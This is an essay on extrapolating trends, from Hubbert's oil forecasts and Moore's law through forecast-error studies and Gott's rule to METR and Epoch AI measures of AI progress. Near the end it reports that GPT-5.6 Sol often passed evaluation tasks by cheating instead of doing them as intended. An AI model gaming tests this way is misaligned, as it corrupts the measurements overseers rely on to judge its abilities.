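M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, had a better argument for a ceiling than the IEA did. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he noted that American oil production had doubled every 8.7 years from 1880 to 1930, and that no finite resource could sustain such growth for long. Production must start and end at zero, and its total cannot exceed the amount of recoverable oil. He estimated that amount at 150 billion barrels for the United States, which had already used 52.5 billion.

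If output falls about as gradually as it rose, it peaks when half the oil is gone. The country was 22.5 billion barrels short of 75 billion, half of the estimated 150 billion. That was about nine years' output at the 1955 rate, which puts the peak at about 1965. Hubbert then tested what would happen if his estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, an error equal to eight of the huge East Texas oil fields. This moves the halfway point by only 25 billion barrels, which a growing industry soon produces. His second curve peaked in about 1970.

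US oil production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. By 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) recounts how people came to call Hubbert a prophet and an oracle.

Then drillers learned to get oil out of shale and other dense rock, through which it barely flows. They turn the well sideways to follow the layer of rock, then pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack it and keep the cracks open. The EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) reports that output passed the old peak in 2018, reaching just under 11 million barrels a day. It reached 13.7 million in 2025, and the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 14.3 million for 2027. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all,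 more than Hubbert's higher estimate.

The amount of oil underground had not changed. Hubbert's ceiling was the amount people could recover, which depends on methods and price. He wrote that the techniques of 1956 recovered only about a third of the oil in the ground. He expected better techniques to slow the decline after the peak, not to produce a higher peak. Price matters because a new shale well has to pay for itself. According to the EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), wells in the two largest basins of the main shale region break even at $63 to $69 a barrel. At 1960s prices, nobody would have drilled them, even with today's methods.

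Hubbert gave an example of a moving ceiling in the same paper. Oil production in Illinois peaked early in the century and declined for 25 years, until geologists began exploring with seismographs in 1937. It peaked again in 1940, about four times as high. Hubbert expected a third rise there, yet he drew a single peak for the whole country. Deming is too harsh in thinking that this made the method worthless from the start, and in attributing the mistake largely to the politics of Hubbert, who had belonged to a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. Hubbert's second curve would have helped someone planning a refinery in 1960, because it gave the date of the peak 14 years ahead and the direction of production for most of the next four decades, although new fields in Alaska interrupted the decline until 1985.

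Hubbert's critics disputed how much oil there was. The economist Richard Gonzalez wrote in 1957 that the estimate of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, and cited a government estimate of 300 billion. Hubbert was right that production must eventually fall to zero and that it can peak several times first, but his principle can't be used to identify which peak is the last.

### The curve and the story

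These cases support an argument for trusting a curve more than the best available explanation of what causes it. Such an explanation covers current methods and the obstacles ahead, but usually leaves out methods that nobody has invented yet, which may be what keeps the trend going. As an obstacle gets closer, solving it becomes more profitable, so more people try. A forecaster in 1999 could describe the trouble with silicon dioxide exactly, but could not have named the material that Intel would use eight years later. The past curve reflects many obstacles that people overcame, including some that the forecaster has never heard of. Its growth rate is therefore some evidence of how good people are at overcoming them, even if nobody can say how the next solution will work.

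The argument is good, but it proves less than people sometimes want it to. In 1975 the curve alone pointed to another decade of yearly doubling, and Moore made a much better forecast by separating the causes of the growth and asking which could continue. Solutions can also arrive late. The one for American oil production took 38 years, and a trend that resumes after 38 years has failed for almost any practical purpose. Clock speeds stopped rising even though the industry had the same engineers and incentives that kept transistor counts rising. Economies can depart from their trends too. Spain's grew by more than 3% a year for over a decade before 2008, then took until 2017 to return to its earlier size.

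An obstacle that affects every available method justifies more confidence that a trend will stop than one that affects a single method. Silicon dioxide was only one possible insulator, and the drilling methods of 1956 were only one way to extract oil. The leakage that ended the rise in clock speeds, however, affected every ordinary silicon transistor. People often can't tell beforehand which kind of obstacle they are facing, as the confident predictions about photolithography show.

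The more serious objection is selection bias. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and people rarely name a law after a trend that broke within five years. Suppose 100 trends start together and each has an even chance of breaking each decade. After fifty years, about three are left. They look like laws of nature, and each has outlasted many predictions of its end. But by assumption they are no sturdier than the other 97, and each still has an even chance of breaking in the next decade.

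Selection can even affect which points appear on a single chart. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and Mollick found the reason in a later paper by Moore. Moore was charting the most complex chips anyone could make, and almost no products from those years came close. Including the chips on sale at the time would have made the curve less regular. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in 1977 without explaining this, and readers took it for a record of nearly twenty years of steady growth.

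The famous examples of trends that stopped, such as Concorde and the nuclear boom, are also a selective sample. More examples of trends that stopped or continued won't show how often trends last. To find that out, someone has to take a list of trends made before anyone knew the outcomes and follow every trend on it.

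## How accurate are trend forecasts, and how long do trends last?

Nobody seems to have drawn up such a list in advance, but researchers have come close by testing forecasts against old records of many technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, using every record they could find that ran for at least ten years without a gap. For each year in each record, they fitted curves to the costs up to that year and checked them against the costs that followed. This is a hold-out test, which measures how well a curve forecasts rather than how well it fits the past.

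### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. The best known is the general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed the main alternative, Wright's law, in 1936. In his formula, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles, as the cost of solar panels does. A third formula uses yearly production instead of the running total, and the other three are variations or combinations.

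Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. (Pearl and Reed's population curve of 1940 had the same fault.) The remaining formulas did about equally well. Forecast accuracy varied roughly ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Devendra Sahal had suggested in 1979 why the two laws might be hard to tell apart. Suppose that cost falls exponentially while total output Q grows exponentially:

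cost = C × e^(−mt) and Q = A × e^(gt)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m and total output Q grows exponentially at rate g, then cost is proportional to Q^(−m/g), which is Wright's law. Total output grew roughly exponentially in almost every record, so Wright's law and Moore's law gave nearly the same forecasts. They would differ if production suddenly sped up, because Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would predict the same rate as before. The database has too few such cases to show which law forecasts better. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

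Moore's law is easier to use than Wright's law because it needs only the date. To use Wright's law, a forecaster must first forecast production and decide what counts as the same product. *The structure of technological learning* shows that this decision can matter for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Different defensible ways of dividing experience between designs and regions led to materially different cost estimates, even when costs fell by the same percentage with each doubling of experience.

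In the 2013 study, the square root of the errors rose steadily as forecasts looked further ahead, so the errors themselves grew faster than in a straight line. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected the 2020 forecast to be off by a factor of about two and the 2030 forecast by a factor of about five.

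### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of the error. They work with the natural logarithm of the cost, y, which falls along a straight line when the cost falls exponentially. Each year it changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random amount whose typical size is K:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + noise

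This is a random walk with drift. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the forecaster starts from the new price and doesn't expect it to return to the old trend line. Nagy and colleagues expected prices to return to that line, so their solar forecast began with a sudden drop.

To estimate the drift, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes. The result depends only on the first and last costs in that period, so the forecast is a straight line through those two points, extended τ years ahead. It can go wrong in two ways. The noise of the coming τ years adds up, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with an expected squared error of K²/m, and τ years of extrapolation multiply the mistake by τ. This contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

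expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, the error in the estimated drift is the larger part.

The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short record gives a poor idea of it. In units of the estimated noise, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The expected squared error of a five-year forecast is 2 × 10 = 20 with five years of data (five yearly changes) and about 1.12 × 6.25 = 7.0 with twenty. The typical error is the square root, or about 4.5 and 2.6 respectively.

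| Record behind a five-year forecast | Typical error, in units of the true yearly noise | Typical error, in units of the estimated yearly noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 yearly changes | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the last column, fifteen more years of data reduce the error by about 40%, but much of that gain comes from a better estimate of the noise. The forecast itself gets only about a fifth closer to the truth. No record is long enough to bring the error below 2.2, because past data cannot include future noise.

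Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made over 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on just five yearly changes. The errors grew with forecast distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. When they adjusted for this, using the same adjustment for every technology, the formula fitted well at nearly all distances. For a five-year forecast based on a twenty-year record, the adjustment raises the typical error to about 3.3 times the yearly noise.

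Solar panel prices, for example, fell by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. Over five years, the trend alone implies a fall of 39%. The price will probably fall, but the amount is much less certain. With a typical error of 3.3 times the yearly noise, the price has about a two-in-three chance of ending up between 1% and 63% lower.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. By Farmer and Lafond's fit, a technology whose cost drops 39% a year would have yearly noise of about 40%. A forecaster with twenty years of data would expect its cost to fall by a factor of 12 in five years, but the same two-in-three range runs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 45.

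We can now check a forecast of solar panel prices based on 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when panels cost 82 cents a watt. It gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The same method gives a median forecast for 2025 of about 25 cents in 2013 money. The actual 2025 price was around 10 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. That was near the bottom of the method's 95% range, with about a 7% chance of a price that low.

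They also made forecasts from records of different lengths, from four yearly changes to sixteen. The errors shrank as the records grew longer, by about as much as they should if each technology had kept the same drift throughout. If trends often broke, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. This result is better evidence that trends last than any number of famous examples, although it covers only a decade or two.

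The sample makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical records stop by 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Those records therefore exclude the 1973 oil crisis, which made the chemicals' raw materials much more expensive.

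Costs also differ from puppies in that they can keep halving without reaching a ceiling. They may reach a floor, since materials are never free, but a floor is as hard to locate as a ceiling. Energy modellers have repeatedly assumed a minimum price for solar panels, and the actual price has fallen below it. In Farmer and Lafond's test, progress was slightly slower than forecast beyond about eleven years. The puppy argument would lead one to expect such a slowdown, but few of the records are long enough to show it.

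### Experts against curves

The usual alternative to extending a curve is to ask experts. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked existing expert estimates of future costs, and forecasts from four statistical methods based on Moore's or Wright's law, against the actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

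The statistical methods did better than the experts. Each forecast came with a range that should contain the actual cost nine times in ten, and the statistical ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the middle statistical forecast was also closer to the actual cost than the experts' was for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against concluding that statistical methods generally beat experts. Six technologies are a small sample, and their results were not independent because the same climate policies and markets affected all of them.

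Expert forecasts and curve-based forecasts both underestimated progress in five of the six cases. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error in long-range forecasts, so there is no obvious correction to apply to every trend forecast.

Experts' cost forecasts can be too high or too low. In a 2015 survey by Berkeley Lab, wind power experts gave low estimates that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high, and within five years costs had fallen below them. But Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The experts were overconfident in both cases. Savage, Davis and colleagues report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often.

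Experts may do better if they are asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be adapted for each customer, then looked up how fast technologies of that kind had become cheaper. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. The method suits new technologies with little data of their own, because experts choose the reference class and the rate comes from past data on that class.

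### Jumps above the trend

Sometimes progress leaps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends.

It measures a leap in years of progress at the old rate. For example, suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 units a year, and jumps to 800 five years later. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the leap is 95 years.

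| Trend | Example of a leap | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of explosives for their weight | Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
| Air speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 |
| Ratings of chess programs, 1984–2018 | None | Under 10 |

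Twenty of the 38 trends contained a leap of at least ten years, and fifteen contained one of at least a hundred. Twelve trends (32%) contained a leap of a hundred years or more that was also a clear break from a well-established pattern. Only ten events caused all of these breaks.

AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, so the group treats its figures as a loose upper bound. They don't show that a third of all trends contain such a break. Changes that people remember as great leaps often turn out to be gradual. In the forum discussion *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a participant in the project looked at seven technologies that AI Impacts had studied and that someone else had independently listed as likely big leaps, and found that only three of them were.

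The size of a leap also depends on the trend before it. The Eiffel Tower counts as a leap of about 10,000 years, largely because record heights had risen slowly since the pyramids. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven leaps if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if one fits a hyperbola.

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measure. Of sixteen trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, eleven had a leap of a century or more. Six trends measured something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day, and none of them had a leap that large. The samples are small, but it makes sense that designers can push one feature a long way if they sacrifice others.

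About one new data point in seventy was a large, clear leap. This figure is more useful for forecasting a few years ahead, but it also comes from trends chosen for their leaps. The investigation did not count trends that suddenly stopped.

### As long again

None of these studies predicts when a trend will end. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a trend never ends, although the forecast errors eventually grow large enough to obscure it. People who don't know what causes a trend sometimes use its age to estimate when it will end.

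The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the best-known version of this rule in *Nature* in 1993. Suppose that something lasts T years in all, and that an observer comes across it after a years. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in its life, the fraction f = a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining life is

r = T − a = a × (1 − f)/f

There is a 90% chance that f lies between 0.05 and 0.95. At f = 0.95, the remaining life r is a × 0.05/0.95, or 1/19 of the past life a. At f = 0.05, it is a × 0.95/0.05, or 19 times the past life. So there is a 90% chance that the remaining life is between 1/19 and 19 times the past life. The median remaining life, at f = 0.5, equals the past life. The chance that the thing lasts at least h more years is a/(a + h).

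Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He estimated a 50% chance that the wall would last between a third of its age and three times its age longer, or 2 years 8 months to 24 years. It fell twenty years later, within that range.

A similar idea is called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long shows would run. People usually apply it to things that do not wear out, such as books and ideas.

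The rule's 90% interval for how much longer a twenty-year-old trend will last runs from about one year to 380 years, which is too wide to be useful for planning. The rule is more informative about the near future. It gives a five-year-old trend a 50% chance of lasting another five years, and a twenty-year-old trend an 80% chance. A longer record therefore raises the estimated chance that a trend will continue, and it also makes a forecast from the trend more accurate while the trend lasts.

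### Seven more years of AI progress?

In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He calls it Lindy's law and recommends it as the default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend.

He illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. For a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers, the formula above gives the first about a one in 900 million chance of erupting within the hour, and the second about an 86% chance. The first is so unlikely to erupt because that would mean the visitor had arrived at the very end of a very long wait.

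Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. Under the rule, its median remaining life is seven years, and the chance that it ends within two is 2/(7 + 2) = 22%. He calls seven years the average, but the average is infinite. An era of age a has an a/(a + h) chance of lasting another h years, and that chance falls too slowly as h increases for the average to be finite.

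He warns that the calculation ignores everything people know about AI, and admits he isn't sure what its assumed distribution of lifetimes would mean here. He also reports that forecasters who study the causes in detail expect developers to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, which is, if anything, shorter than the default.

Several readers objected that the rule works only for certain kinds of process, and that nobody has shown that growth trends are among them. The rule follows if the share of trends that survive beyond age t is proportional to 1/t. If the share is proportional to 1/t² instead, a seven-year-old trend has a median of 2.9 years left and a 40% chance of ending within two years. If it is proportional to 1/√t, the median is 21 years and the chance is 12%. One reader complained that the rule's precise-looking mathematics hides ignorance.

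Suppose that each trend has a constant risk of breaking, but the forecaster doesn't know how large the risk is and starts by treating every value as equally likely. A trend that has lasted a long time then probably has a low risk of breaking, and the chance that a trend of age a lasts for a further time h is exactly a/(a + h). But if the forecaster already knows the risk, the trend's age adds no information, as with the hundred imaginary trends that each had an even chance of breaking every decade. The forecast therefore depends on what the forecaster believed about the risk before looking at the trend, and treating every value as equally likely is one such belief.

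The starting date is just as open to choice. Alexander gives 2017 as an alternative and calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. (He ties 2017 to the language model GPT-1, which actually came out in 2018. The design it used dates from 2017.)

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years | 90% interval for the remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: neural networks take over image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% | 9 months to 266 years |
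| 2017: researchers publish the design behind GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 6 months to 171 years |
| 2019: Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 4 months to 133 years |
| 2024: first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering | 2 years | 50% | 5 weeks to 38 years |

Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, but people can disagree about when that was. Still, every row of the table gives the trend at least an even chance of lasting two more years. That is enough for his main purpose, since someone who claims to know nothing about the causes can't also be confident that progress is about to stop. The same rule gives even odds that progress will stop by 2033, so it doesn't predict endless growth.

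Another reader doubted that people come across trends at random moments. A fad has the most followers at its height, so someone who has just heard of it has probably arrived late. If the number of people paying attention rises steadily from zero over a trend's life, half of them arrive after 71% of it has passed. The median remaining life is then 41% of the trend's current age, or 2.9 years for a trend that is seven years old. This objection is serious for AI, which far more people follow now than in 2019. But people have been asking since the 1970s when Moore's law would end, and most of them did not ask near the end.

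The most damaging objection to Gott's rule is that people nearly always know something besides the current age of the thing they are forecasting. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet Gott that each of six dogs, all over ten years old, would die before reaching twice its age. The rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, but Gott declined the bet. For a two-month-old puppy the rule errs in the other direction, giving it only a 5% chance of living another three years and two months. Both answers are absurd, yet someone who met many dogs at random moments in their lives would find that the rule's 90% interval was right nine times in ten. The rule would underestimate how long most of the puppies had left and overestimate it for most of the old dogs, so anyone who knows how long dogs live can make better forecasts.

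Alexander's demand that sceptics produce a model of what drives progress is a fair reply, but a forecaster who has such a model has little need of the rule. Someone who has studied the cost of data centres and the supply of training data has no reason to rely on the age of the trend.

Gott's rule is based only on how long a trend has lasted, whereas the obstacles to growth usually depend on size. A quantity that has doubled every year for seven years is 128 times as large as it was. Seven more years would multiply it by 128 again, along with any money or electricity that has to double with it. One reader gave the example of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. Its quarterly data-centre revenue had grown about fifteenfold in three years. Under the rule, it has an even chance of growing at that pace for another three years, which would bring it close to a trillion dollars a quarter.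 Investors clearly don't expect this, or they would value the company at many times its present price.

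## What do the curves of AI progress measure, and have forecasts from them held?

AI capability has no unit of measurement, unlike Nvidia's revenue or a puppy's weight. Charts of AI progress have to plot something else, such as the percentage of a test that a model gets right or the length of the tasks it can complete. The shape of the curve depends a good deal on which measure is used.

### Test scores

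A test score cannot exceed 100%, so a chart of scores must eventually flatten. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

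That curve will be flat from now on, whatever happens to AI, just as a puppy on a kitchen scale that goes up to 5 kg would seem to stop growing at two months. Scores near zero also hide progress, because a model can improve a lot at research mathematics before it solves its first problem. Errors in a benchmark can lower the highest score a model can get, since a correct answer loses marks if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's correction dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers.

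### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets round saturation by combining dozens of tests. In its Capabilities Index, each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the test is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to the results of many models on many tests. If a model scores 95% on an old test and 10% on a new one, the difference indicates how much harder the new test is, so the index can keep rising after the old test has saturated. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150.

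The formula also shows why a saturated test is poor evidence of a slowdown. If C rises by the same amount every year, the score on any one test follows a logistic curve exactly. The two FrontierMath results, 5% and 97.6%, came fourteen months apart. If they are treated as coming from the same problems, an equal amount of progress over the next fourteen months would raise the score to 99.997%. That is a gain of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 93 in the first period, even though the model would have improved equally in both.

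To see whether progress had changed pace, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index score at each date up to December 2025. The lines fit best with a break in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it, or 90% faster. The date is approximate, because a break some months earlier or later might fit nearly as well. Two lines also always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't prove that the pace changed. But the faster pace has roughly continued. A later fit, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier.

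### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, a researcher usually estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the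 results, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

For example, a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), has an 82% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour and a 22% chance of completing one that takes 96 hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is only about 70 minutes for this model.

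Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, as for any exponential trend. If the natural logarithm rises by b per day, the horizon doubles every 0.693/b days.

The horizon refers to human labour, as one of the original paper's main authors explains in a correction published by METR (2026), though people often take it for the length of time that a model can work by itself. Models usually finish much faster than a person would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code may need far less. A model also doesn't have an even chance at every task near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours on the task suite then in use, always succeeded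 at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The same progress on two scales

The table shows four of METR's measurements, the first three from its January 2026 figures and the last from its March figures.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | Gain per month since the model above | Doublings per year since the model above |
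|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 2.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 84 minutes | 3.5 |

In minutes, progress since GPT-4 has exploded. In doublings, it sped up once and then stayed at roughly the new pace.

The Epoch index behaves like the column of doublings. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, 15 points a year is one doubling every four months. The earlier 8 points a year is one doubling every seven and a half months, close to the rate METR first reported. Two people can therefore agree on how capable each model is, while one calls AI progress linear and the other calls it exponential.

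Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for measuring AI capability is the right one. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a measure on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability. If he is right, we can use scores to judge which of two models is better, but the question of whether capability itself is growing exponentially has no answer.

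In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from task lengths that double every seven months and conclude that within six years AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable as today. Six years contain just over ten doublings, so task length would indeed grow that much. But a person who can finish a 1,000-hour project is not 1,000 times as capable as one who can finish an hour's work. On the Epoch index, the same ten doublings would add about 50 points, taking a model from 150 to 200, and it would make no more sense to call that model a third more capable.

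Lewis's argument is weaker against a claim that the measured quantity will reach some threshold. Whether a model can do a task that takes a programmer a week is a question with an answer, and an employer may care about the answer even if week-long tasks don't correspond to a fixed point on a scale of intelligence.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months, or a little over 200 days, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) recalculated it in January 2026 with the enlarged suite, and the result depends heavily on where the data begin:

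| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of the enlarged suite uses their old values.)

Over two years, the slowest of these rates gives a 13-fold increase and the fastest a nearly 300-fold increase. The shorter windows are more relevant if progress did change pace, but they include fewer models. Even for the period from 2023, METR's 95% range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days.

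The measured speed of AI progress depends partly on which tasks METR uses. METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, and this change alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though both calculations used mostly the same models. The measured time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

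METR also found a mistake in its own calculations and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and for the strongest models this had raised the horizon. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20% but made little difference to the trend. Poleg's *Old/New* uses doubling times from a later METR results file, which includes models up to April 2026. They are about 188 days over all the data and 129 days since 2023.

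### Readings above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. People had completed only five of those 31 while being timed, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. When a model passes most of the long tasks, few data are left to show where its success rate falls to one half, so the estimated horizon depends increasingly on the formula used to calculate it.

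METR's March post describes a small experiment with Opus 4.6, which sometimes failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which pushes its midpoint towards longer tasks.

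When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Models might have seen those tasks in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at one type of problem that was common among them. In either case, a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot when horizons are this long.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates rank that high partly because someone overestimated them, just as the highest score in an exam is usually partly due to luck. Correcting for this might lower the best horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

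In June 2026 the difficulty was cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often found ways to pass a task without doing it as intended. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

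METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Someone who expected exponential growth and someone who expected a plateau could each have found a figure to support their view in the same test results.

### Extending the trend to the age of the universe

The 89-day doubling time is a good subject for the puppy treatment. Start from 12 hours in February 2026 and keep doubling:

| Horizon | Hours of human work | Date |
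|---|---|---|
| A working month | 167 | January 2027 |
| A working year | 2,000 | November 2027 |
| A forty-year career | 80,000 | March 2029 |
| The age of the universe (13.8 billion years) | 1.2 × 10^14 | August 2036 |

Reaching the last row takes 43 doublings, assuming a person who works day and night. Assuming office hours instead would make the date about six months earlier.

Extending the time-horizon trend without limit gives an absurd result, but for a different reason than extending a puppy's growth until it outweighs the Earth. The puppy would need more matter than it could ever eat. A long time horizon has no such requirement, because the hours only label how hard a task is. METR gets the label by timing a person, and nobody has ever timed a person on a task longer than a career. METR also doesn't count a large job as one long task if it splits into separate parts, so a thousand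 one-hour problems are still one-hour problems. Projects that take centuries of labour nearly always split into parts, which is why organizations rather than individuals carry them out.

On this trend, the measure stops meaning much before the end of the decade, though the models could keep improving afterwards. A model that completed every task in the suite would have no finite horizon, since no task would be long enough to reduce its success rate to one half. An infinite horizon, unlike an infinite dog, is possible, because it requires only that a model be better than the test. The calculation refutes the claim that task length will grow without limit, but it leaves open whether a model will manage a working month by early 2027, which is only four doublings from the start.

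### One year of the trend

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes. A forecaster who relied on the seven-month doubling time (207 days) would have expected the leading model to have a horizon of 190 minutes a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, nearly four times as long as that forecast.

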